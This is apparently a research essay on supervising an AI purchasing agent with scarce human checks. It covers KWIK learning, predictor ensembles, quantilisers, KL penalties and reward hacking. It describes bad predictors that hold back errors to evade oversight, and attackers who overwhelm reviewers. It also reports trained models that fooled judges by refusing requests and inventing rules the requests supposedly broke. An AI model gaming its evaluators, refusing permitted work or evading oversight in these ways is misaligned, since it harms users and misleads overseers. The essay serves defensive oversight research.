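*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which the learner must never guess. An adversary picks a target rule from a class the learner knows, then presents cases in any order. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the right one or decline to answer. If it declines, it receives the right answer or a noisy observation of it. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner declines must also have a fixed limit, called a KWIK bound. This differs from a mistake bound, which limits the number of wrong answers.

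Li and colleagues explain the advantage with a choice between three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the learner does not know the weights. The middle route costs 13. After taking it, an ordinary learner might assume equal weights, estimate that each of the other routes costs 14, and never try them, although one costs only 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs it can deduce from those it has already seen. It cannot deduce the cost of the cheaper route, which includes a feature whose weight it has no evidence about, so it tries that route.

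Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, applied this approach to a simplified version of Christiano's problem in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system has n predictors. One is good, the others may be "arbitrarily evil", and nobody knows which one is good. The system answers each question before it sees the next. If the predictors with good scores so far agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, gives the human's answer and scores each predictor by how well it predicted that answer.

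A short proof shows how well this works in the simplest case. The proof assumes that every predictor gives a definite answer, that one predictor and the human are always right, and that the system discards any predictor that disagrees with a human answer.

- When the remaining predictors agree, the one that is always right is among them, so their answer is right.
- When they disagree, the system gives the human's answer, which is right. At least one remaining predictor gave a different answer, so the system discards it.

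The system starts with n predictors and never discards the one that is always right, so it can discard at most n − 1. Since every question to the human removes at least one predictor, the system asks at most n − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

With 1,000 predictors, the purchasing agent would ask at most 999 questions, which is ten days' work for reviewers who rate 100 purchases a day. If each question happened to divide the predictors in half, about ten questions would be enough. The limit covers only the total, so hundreds of disagreements could arise on the first morning. Reviewers would need about 100 hours to answer 999 questions at six minutes each, and the purchases would have to wait.

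Under majority voting, the same 1,000 predictors need at most nine corrections. At a random check rate of 1%, that means up to 900 bad purchases on average. Taylor's scheme prevents all of these but requires as many as 999 questions. The agent also can no longer act first and be rated later, which was one of the attractions of counterfactual oversight.

### The price of never guessing

A learner can ask fewer questions if it uses the structure of the problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, a learner that memorised the result for every possible group might need about a million questions. But only 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker are possible, so a learner that compares pairs needs at most 379.

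Other problems become far harder when the learner is not allowed to guess. Suppose reviewers approve a purchase only if it meets every requirement on a private list, drawn from 40 possible requirements. A learner that rejects every purchase it is unsure about makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, or about a million, because it has to see that many rejected purchases before it can be certain about the next one.

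The guessing learner's only mistakes are rejections of good purchases. An organisation that loses much less from a missed bargain than from a fraud may therefore prefer an agent that rejects when in doubt to one that always asks. Reviewers would still have to rate some of the rejected purchases, or the approval model would get no data showing that it was too strict.

Inconsistent reviewers also raise the price, since one rating no longer settles a question. To estimate how often reviewers approve a single kind of purchase to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, a KWIK learner needs

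ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

ratings. For an estimate within 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, that is 738 ratings.

The number of predictors matters even more. An approval model with 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Majority voting would need at most 100 corrections to find the right one, but the limit on questions in Taylor's scheme would be about 10³⁰. According to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, it is hard to show that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones, whereas a modern reward model has billions of adjustable numbers.

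An algorithm can measure how much predictors disagree without listing them. The one in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) considers all the predictors that fit past data well and calculates the highest and lowest cost that any of them assigns to each possible label for a new case. It queries a label's true cost only if this range is wide and the label could still be the best choice. In a test on sorting news articles into categories, it did better than ordinary training while using 16 times fewer queries.

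Its guarantees do not extend to neural networks. They assume that some predictor in the class gives the correct expected costs, and the efficient calculation also requires that any weighted average of two predictors in the class belongs to it. Even then, processing n cases may take a number of calculations proportional to n⁵, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments. Without favourable assumptions about noise, they could guarantee little improvement over labelling cases at random.

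### Bad moments, strange questions and shared errors

Searching for disagreements can be dangerous if the system can put any question to the human, because a bad predictor could disagree with the good one about a strange question that harms whoever reads it. For the purchasing agent, this might be an invented product page containing text that misleads the reviewer. To avoid this, Taylor's scheme has the system ask only questions that come up in its ordinary work. She argues that such questions are unlikely to be harmful to ask if the rest of the system is sound.

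Strange questions can be a nuisance even when no predictor is bad. Arbital notes that learners that choose their own questions often choose ones that are ambiguous only because they make little sense. It suggests drawing the questions from a realistic model of what might be asked. That works for a purchasing agent whose suppliers resemble those it has dealt with before, but it helps less against a new kind of fraud, which a model of ordinary pages would rarely produce.

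A bad predictor can also agree with the others until the worst moment. In the simple case above, the system discards a bad predictor after one wrong answer, so each can cause only one question. But with 999 bad predictors, each could hold back its wrong answer until a purchase is urgent. Taylor's partial solution is for the system to predict which questions are likely to come up and ask the human early about those on which the predictors disagree. She would keep this search weak, so that it neither examines the predictors' inner workings nor considers a huge number of possible questions. A bad predictor would then have little influence over which question the human sees. But a weak search will miss some of the disagreements that matter, and the agent will still have to stop and ask about those when they arise.

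Neither precaution helps if all the predictors make the same mistake. The proof assumes that one of them is always right. If an organisation trains five approval models on the same ratings, all five may approve the same fraudulent page. The system then detects no disagreement, so it doesn't ask a human, and the bad purchases continue without limit. Optimisation makes this more likely, because an agent that searches for purchases with a high average score across the five models will tend to find those that all five overrate. A purchase that only one model overrates gets a smaller increase in its average score.

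### Trading mistakes for questions

Later work allows some mistakes but limits both mistakes and questions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that sees the right answer only when it consults an expert, much as the purchasing agent learns only from checks. The system has N classifiers, each of which can answer a case or defer to the expert, and one of them always defers. The paper compares the system with the classifier that defers least among those that never give a wrong answer.

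The basic method keeps every classifier that the expert has not yet contradicted. If at least one of these would answer the current case, the system consults the expert with probability p and discards any classifier that gave a wrong answer. Otherwise, it uses an answer from one of the remaining classifiers. A faulty classifier makes at most 1/p errors on average before the expert catches it, so with N classifiers the system makes at most about N/p mistakes. Over T cases, it consults the expert at most about pT more times than the best classifier would.

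For 100 classifiers and a million cases, a rate of 1% gives about 10,000 mistakes and 10,000 extra consultations. A higher rate reduces the mistakes and increases the consultations in the same proportion. Gangrade and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with high probability but has larger constants. They also show that every method faces this trade-off as the number of cases, T, grows. If mistakes grow no faster than T^μ in the worst case, extra consultations must grow about as fast as T^(1−μ).

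The classifier that always defers can never be wrong, so the system never discards it, and the classifiers are never unanimous about an answer. The system therefore tosses the coin even when all the other classifiers agree. If they share an error, a consultation will eventually expose it and the system will discard them all at once, a protection that Taylor's scheme lacks.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead limits what the adversary can harm. Ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution, and the adversary can insert as many others as it likes. The learner can decline to answer. Its total error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of ordinary cases it declined, so declining an inserted case does not add to the error. The learner never finds out which cases the adversary inserted, but it sees the right answer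 after every case.

In the earlier example of an unknown price cut-off, an adversary could cause mistakes indefinitely. A learner never gives a wrong answer if it declines to judge any price in the gap between the highest known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be too high. It also declines few ordinary purchases. After c ordinary purchases, the next one falls in the gap only if its price is closer to the cut-off than any earlier price on the same side. The probability of this is at most 2/(c + 1), so the learner declines fewer than 28 of a million ordinary purchases on average. Any purchases the adversary inserts can only narrow the gap.

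For more complicated rules, the results depend on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. For price cut-offs, d is 1, because no cut-off approves the higher of two prices and rejects the lower. Goel and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary cases can keep its total error to the order of d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce this to d log T. For any β above zero, their learner makes at most

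d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

mistakes and declines an average of at most 2T/β ordinary cases. With a million cases and d equal to 1, setting β to a million gives at most 48 mistakes and two declined cases. Setting it to 1,000 halves the mistakes to 24 but raises the declined cases to 2,000.

An organisation rarely knows the distribution of its ordinary cases, and the guarantees are much weaker without it. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that some classes with a VC dimension of only 1 force a total error of order √T over T cases, although price cut-offs do not. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first useful guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d, against an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for this setting,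 about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) declined cases for any α from 0 up to 1. With a million cases and d equal to 1, that could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 declined cases, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 declined cases, ignoring constants.

These results are too optimistic for the purchasing agent in two ways. Reviewers do not reveal the right answer after every purchase. They also must spend time on every purchase the agent declines to judge, including those inserted by an attacker. In this theory, a fraudster who sends hundreds of borderline offers does not add to the learner's error, but checking those offers could take up the reviewers' whole day.

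### Tests on reward models

Developers usually estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several versions of all or part of it and measuring how much their scores differ. Recent tests of using these differences to choose what to label have given mixed results.

The most favourable result comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). For each request, 30 language models generated answers, and a group of small neural networks estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system then chose two answers for comparison, and the researchers retrained the reward model after each batch. They matched or beat methods with fixed selection rules while using as little as one-sixth of the labels. The two best selection methods chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and they did better than a method that chose the most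 uncertain pairs. The reduction in labels is therefore only partly evidence for directing checks to where predictions disagree.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting training comparisons by uncertainty instead of at random. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences between the models' own current answers. Selecting by uncertainty did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a model's current answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it most of what it needs.

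Active selection did help where training was least stable. With random selection, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to avoid harmful answers lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard ability tests under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, it lost almost nothing. This may be the more important result for an organisation that worries more about rare disasters than average quality, although it comes from a few runs and one selection method.

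In both studies, AI models supplied the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with crowdworkers' preferences. On simulated preferences, its active method usually matched or beat the alternatives. On the crowdworkers' preferences, no method did better by choosing comparisons than by taking them at random. No method predicted these preferences well either, so the test may show only that the labels were inconsistent.

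The quality of the uncertainty estimates matters too. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of producing them and suggests that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates to send uncertain comparisons to a more capable AI judge instead of to people, who then have more time for the cases the judge cannot settle.

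All these experiments measure average performance, or the number of labels needed to reach it. None measures how soon directed labelling finds a rare, high-scoring error deliberately hidden in the reward model. They therefore give little reason to expect directed checks to catch the fraudulent supplier sooner, and no reason to use only directed checks.

### Dividing the checks

An organisation can reserve some checks for randomly chosen decisions and use the rest where its predictors disagree. Suppose the purchasing agent's approval models have ten errors between them. Eight cause disagreements, which the agent refers to a reviewer before it buys. All the models share the other two. The reviewers rate 100 purchases a day, and 50 directed checks are enough to cover every disagreement.

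| Random checks a day | Directed checks a day | Bad purchases from the eight errors that cause disagreement | Bad purchases from the two shared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

If the organisation keeps a fraction r of its checks random, each shared error causes 1/r times as many bad purchases as before. Directing the other checks therefore reduces the total number of bad purchases only if r is larger than the fraction of errors that are shared. In this example, two of the ten errors are shared, so the total falls as long as more than 20 of the 100 checks stay random.

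The earlier minimum check rate still applies to errors that the models share, because disagreement cannot reveal them. If fixing these errors takes Mₛ corrections and the organisation will accept B bad decisions from them, the random check rate must be at least Mₛ/B. Two shared errors and a tolerance of 5,000 bad purchases would require only four random checks a day. But Mₛ is as hard to know in advance as M. Models trained on the same ratings, or built from the same language model, probably share more of their errors than models with separate origins.

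Random checks are also the only way to find out how often the models share errors. Reviewers can estimate how many bad purchases all the models approve by rating a random sample of purchases the models agreed on. Directed checks give no information about these purchases. For the same reason, Gibbs and colleagues' method relies on spot checks of decisions in which the system is confident.

The organisation should select the random checks from all purchases, before it looks at which ones the models dispute, and should still do those checks when reviewers are busy. Otherwise, an attacker could use borderline offers to create so many disputed purchases that reviewers skip the random checks, and then exploit an error that all the models share. If there are more disputed purchases than reviewers can check, it is safer to let those purchases wait.

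## Limiting the damage between checks

An organisation whose reviewers have no time for more checks can still reduce the harm from errors they have not found. It can limit the damage from any one purchase, for example with a spending limit. It can also limit how hard the agent searches for high-scoring purchases, so that it encounters the approval model's rare errors less often.

### When no single decision matters much

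Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new ratings and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources quickly. If a system tried, its developers would keep rating and retraining it, and its behaviour would change before it did anything irreversible. In a low-stakes situation, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. When conditions change, the system may decide badly for a while, but training on the new decisions corrects it before the bad ones do much harm in total.

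He compares a system that makes T decisions with an aligned system, which decides as its overseers would want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the first system makes decision y at time t and the aligned system makes every later decision. The *harm cap*, ρ, is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two decisions, and k is the delay before a correction takes effect. His goal is for the first system's total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of the aligned system's, where O allows for a constant factor. The bound on the average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows.

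Christiano's argument, for a delay of one decision, goes as follows.

1. Write yₜ for the system's actual decision and y*ₜ for the aligned one. Deviating at time t costs Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), which is at most ρ.
2. Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes that aligned decisions follow, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁).
3. When the costs of all T decisions are added up, the terms in between cancel. The sum is the gap between what the aligned system would have achieved and what the actual system achieved.
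4. Training therefore only has to keep down the sum of these single-decision costs. If the loss is convex and the aligned model stays the same, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example, keeps the sum to the order of ρ√T.

For instance, if aligned purchases would be worth £100 in total, and the agent's three purchases fall short of the aligned choice by £3, £0 and £5, the organisation ends up with £92.

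A loss is convex if the average of two settings of a model never does worse than the two settings do on average. Small downhill steps then lead towards the best setting. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano has no proof for them, but he expects something similar. If training cannot find the best network, that limits unaligned systems as well as aligned ones, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments Christiano knew of were broadly consistent with what he expected, and he was prepared to change his mind if others were not. These reasons are informal, and the one about alignment methods assumes that a separate problem can be solved.

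No one can calculate Uₜ exactly either, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano settles for a system that does as well in expectation as the aligned one, given what people know at the time.

The bound is of little use to a particular organisation. With a day's delay, k is 10,000, and over a million purchases ρk√T is ten million times ρ, which is more than the harm if every purchase were as bad as possible. Having k separate learners take turns improves the bound. Each learner then receives its correction before its next decision, and the total is of order k · ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT), or 100,000ρ. Because ratings are sparse, training on the corrected scores from random checks also raises a √T bound by a factor of about 1/√p, which is ten at a check rate of 1%. An organisation that can estimate the correction count, M, will get more useful figures from M(1/p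 + s·k), the limit on bad decisions derived earlier.

### Spending limits, returns and holding periods

The simplest harm cap is a spending limit. Suppose reviewers must approve any purchase over £1,000 before the purchasing agent can make it. If 0.5% of its purchases exceed that limit, reviewers must check 50 of them a day. That takes half of their time, so random checks of the remaining purchases fall to about 0.5%. Each error then causes an average of 200 bad purchases instead of 100, but no more than £200,000 of harm on average. Without the limit, a single large contract could exceed that amount.

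Reversible purchases also reduce ρ, provided that reviewers find the error in time. Suppose suppliers accept returns for 30 days. At a check rate of 1%, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding an error that causes ten bad purchases a day within that period. If they do, the organisation can search its records and return all the bad purchases. For an error that causes one bad purchase a day, the chance is only 26%. If reviewers find that error after 100 days, which is the average, about 70 of the bad purchases can no longer be returned.

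The organisation can also hold every purchase for as long as a correction takes, and rescore it with the latest approval model before releasing the money. When a check exposes an error, the bad purchases made during the delay are still on hold, so the s·k term disappears. In the earlier example with a trigger share of 5%, a day's delay and a budget of 5,000 bad purchases, no check rate was enough, but with a one-day hold, 20 checks a day are enough. The hold makes everything arrive a day late, and some offers expire.

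None of these caps limits the number of harmful decisions. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. On a smaller scale, a fraudulent supplier can split a £50,000 invoice into 50 purchases of £1,000. A limit on total spending with any new supplier would stop this, unless the supplier trades under 50 names.

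### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which limits the search. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the purchases that the organisation's human buyers might make. It ranks the purchases by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by its original probability. To approximate a quantiliser with q = 1%, the agent could draw 1,000 purchases from that distribution and choose at random among the ten that score highest.

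However wrong the scores are, no purchase becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. In the approximation, a candidate appears on average at most 1,000 times as often as in a single draw, and the agent picks it at most one time in ten, which gives a factor of 100. Write D(a) for the ordinary probability of purchase a, Q(a) for the quantiliser's, and C(a) for any cost, zero or more, that the approval model misses. Then

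Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·C(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·C(a).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, announced her result in *New paper* (2015), which gives two examples. A system that chooses from the top 10% of actions causes at most ten times the expected damage of ordinary behaviour, and one that chooses from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

No strategy with the same guarantee scores higher than the quantiliser. If designers know only that ordinary behaviour has a low expected cost, the condition given in the discussion *explained simply quantilizers*, all of that cost could come from the purchase whose probability the agent has raised most. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest increase, so the agent scores best by applying the full increase to the highest-scoring purchases. Picking the best of 100 candidates also raises probabilities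 by up to 100 times, but its choice ranks on average at the 99th percentile of ordinary purchases, compared with 99.5 for the quantiliser.

If human buyers make one bad purchase in 100,000, an agent with q = 1% makes at most one in 1,000. This limit holds without checks or any knowledge of M, but someone has to know how often ordinary purchases are bad. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to rate about 300,000 ordinary purchases without finding a bad one. At 100 a day, that takes more than eight years. After 300 days without finding one, they could claim only that the rate is below one in 10,000, and the agent's limit would be one bad purchase in 100.

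The guarantee also covers only harms that add up purchase by purchase. Some harms result only from a combination of purchases, such as three contracts that leave the organisation dependent on one supplier. If the agent quantilises each purchase separately, that combination can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

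Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds the condition that the cost C(a) must not hide large benefits. For example, human buyers might place small orders with a second supplier to keep it in business, and the approval model might give those orders low scores. A quantiliser would then drop them. If the unscored benefits have no limit, only plain imitation of the buyers has a guarantee.

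Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, training them on between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations of each. In one task, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. Reinforcement learning exploited the scoring rule in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than it on the true objective each time. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, with q = 1%. In pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers were trained networks that only approximated the ideal distribution. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantiliser an open problem.

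### Penalties for moving away

Developers of language models more often use a *KL penalty*. They train the system to maximise

expected score − β · KL,

where KL is the divergence from the original system and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is easy to train but gives much weaker protection against rare errors. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the system's decisions, so a vast increase in something rare adds little.

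A quantiliser with q = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and at most 0.1% of its purchases are bad in the example. An agent limited only to the same 4.6 nats could make 46% of its purchases bad. To keep the share to 0.1% through a KL limit alone, the organisation would have to hold the divergence to 0.0036 nats, which permits almost no optimisation. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that ranges from KL's average to the quantiliser's largest single increase.

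Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. When the original system's scores are heavy-tailed, some other system achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If the errors cause the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, that system's average quality is no better than the original's.

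The proof raises the chance of an error above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. If P(t) was the original chance, the divergence is about

(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(t)).

If P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 100, then when t is a million, the system makes the extreme decision once in 10,000 times and the divergence is about 0.003 nats. When t is a billion, the divergence is less than 0.000005 nats. If P(t) were e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence would stay near 100 nats however large t became, because extreme errors would be much rarer to begin with.

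Such a system would also be hard to catch with random checks. If the purchasing agent made an extreme purchase once in every 10,000 decisions, it would make only one a day.

Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens, if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, and only middling decisions have any error. The highest scores then go to middling decisions whose errors happen to be in their favor, and average quality returns to its starting level when selection is strong enough.

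They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked light-tailed, and scores for random strings did too, though less clearly. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found only small gains. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence. They could not search every possible text, and light tails alone don't explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that errors and quality are not independent, in which case a KL penalty may not help even with light tails.

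Limiting the range of an approval model's scores is a sensible precaution, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. The limit is a drawback if the true stakes vary widely, because an agent whose score stops rising at a saving of £1,000 has no reason to prefer a saving of £100,000.

### Recent tests of the penalty

In theory, the penalty works better when the score is simply pass or fail. The ideal system under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each decision by e^(score/β). Decisions with the same score get the same multiplier, so if one approved purchase in 100,000 was bad before training, the same proportion is bad afterwards. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) test how far real training departs from this baseline. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the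 right answer and one designated wrong answer.

Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, it averaged 16%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a larger learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average. The problems share the network's parameters, so rejecting an answer on one problem discourages that answer on the others, and accepting it encourages it. By analogy, an exploit that works on every category of purchase is likely to spread during training, while one that works only on stationery may fade. The network was tiny, but the result is a reason to look first for errors that recur across many kinds of decision.

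In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that recent language-model projects omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalising the size of the training gradient instead, which steers the system away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the decision would cause a large change in its score. In their experiments with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges, the gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty. In one run on school mathematics problems, true performance improved with the gradient penalty and collapsed without it. Their theory does not cover errors on broad, flat regions of the score, such as a fraudulent page that works whatever the supplier's name or price.

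### Early stopping and the lowest of several scores

Developers can also stop training before the agent has moved far. To do this, they need a sign of trouble other than the approval model's score, which will keep rising even when something is going wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers a diagnostic for reward hacking that developers can monitor during training to decide when to stop. Human ratings are a more direct signal, but they take much longer to reveal a rise in bad purchases from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 than to reveal a general decline.

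Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that the score used to decide when to stop training can itself be fooled. They used a large language model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it, only some of which reasoned before scoring. They then trained language models against each judge, by default without a KL penalty because they had not found that it improved performance. With judges that did not reason, the gold score eventually fell, and early stopping would have helped. With reasoning judges, the gold score became very high because the models had learned to write answers that fooled the gold standard too, so a rule of stopping only when the gold score fell would have let training continue. A typical answer refused the request, invented a policy that the request supposedly broke, and praised the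 refusal. These answers also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark, where one small model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger one.

The judges' accuracy beforehand did little to predict the behaviour they later produced. After training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers than in that behaviour.

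Another approach scores each decision with several approval models and uses the lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this method and a milder one, which takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the decision. If five models each independently overrate 10% of fraudulent pages, all five overrate the same page about once in 100,000 fraudulent pages. If the models all make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%. Using the lowest score also makes the organisation lose more good purchases. If each of the five models independently rejects 2% of them by mistake, 9.6% are rejected overall.

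Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error matters when the agent uses the average score. With J models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the average has an error variance of

v = σ²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce error as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and a hundred as much as just under two. If the errors are also light-tailed and average zero, the score of the top-rated of K candidates exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 100 candidates, this bound is 3.0σ with one model and 2.4σ with five, and it never falls below 2.1σ however many models are used, so most of the exploitable error remains.

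### Combining the limits

Every bad decision costs at most ρ. Checks limit the expected number of bad decisions to about M(1/p + s·k), and a limit on the search keeps the share of bad decisions, s, small, so that T decisions include at most s·T bad ones. Both limits apply at once, which gives

expected harm ≤ about ρ · min{M(1/p + s·k), s·T}.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes a million decisions over 100 days. Ordinary behaviour is bad once in 100,000 decisions and q is 1%, so s is at most 0.1%. With M = 10, a check rate of 1% and a one-day delay, the checks limit bad purchases to 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100. The limit on search alone allows 1,000. If each bad purchase costs £1,000, the limits are £1.1 million and £1 million respectively.

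Which limit is lower depends on how long the agent runs and how many corrections it needs:

| Decisions (T) | Days | Limit from 1% checks, M = 10 | Limit from 1% checks, M = 1,024 | Limit from search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,100 | 112,640 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 112,640 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 112,640 | 10,000 |

Limiting search is most valuable for a short deployment, or when nobody can estimate M. Checks matter more over a long deployment, because corrected errors stop causing harm while a quantiliser's remaining errors continue at the same rate.

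The check columns already include the effect of the restricted search, which limits the harm from the delay to ten bad purchases per error. If reinforcement learning had led the agent to exploit each error in every purchase, the delay would cause 10,000 bad purchases per error, and the total for M = 10 would be 101,000.

Using both can also do better than the formula implies. Suppose all ten errors are present from the start and each affects one purchase a day. Without checks, they would cause 1,000 bad purchases in 100 days. If reviewers check 1% of purchases, each error causes an average of 63 bad purchases before they find it or the period ends. The total is about 640, including the delay.

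### What each limit costs

A lower harm cap means more purchases held for review or more opportunities missed. We can use the variation in savings on ordinary purchases to estimate the loss from a limit on search. The table assumes that these savings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £10, and that the scores are accurate apart from rare errors.

| Fraction chosen from (q) | Average extra saving per purchase | Largest share of bad purchases | Bad purchases in a million, at most |
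|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | £0 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 10% | £17.50 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1% | £26.70 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | £33.70 | 1% | 10,000 |

Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the saving than the previous one. With a harm cap of £1,000, moving from 10% to 1% saves about £9 million over a million purchases and adds at most £0.9 million of expected harm. Moving from 1% to 0.1% saves another £7 million but could add £9 million of harm.

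An agent that picked the best of 10,000 candidates would save about £38.50 per purchase, so restricting it to q = 1% gives up nearly £12 million over the million purchases. Checking 1% of the purchases costs far less, at about 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, but the checks protect the organisation only if M is small and corrections arrive quickly.

Lowering the cap on harm per purchase can offset some of the expected harm that more search adds. With a cap of £500 instead of £1,000, moving from 1% to 0.1% adds at most £4.5 million of expected harm. The move is then worthwhile as long as the extra reviews cost the organisation less than its £2.5 million net gain.

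## Decisions where one error is too many

A harm cap helps only if the organisation can survive harm of that size, and some decisions have no such cap. The purchasing agent might sign a contract that bankrupts the organisation, or pay its reserves to a fraudster who moves the money abroad within minutes. Checking the decision afterwards would be too late to prevent or reverse the loss.

The formula for the minimum check rate leads to the same conclusion. An organisation that will accept only a 1% chance of a ruinous purchase has a budget B of about 0.01. If the approval model has a single error of this kind, M/B is 100, but a check rate cannot exceed 1.

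The organisation could instead test the agent on simulated purchases and use it only if ruinous ones are rare enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in a million is ruinous, reviewers need to check about three million decisions and find no ruinous ones. At 100 checks a day, this takes 82 years.

Even that rate would be too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day. The purchasing agent makes 3.65 million decisions a year. To keep the yearly chance of a ruinous decision below 1%, the rate of such decisions has to be below one in 365 million. Showing that would take about 1.1 billion checks that find no ruinous decision.

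### Asking before acting

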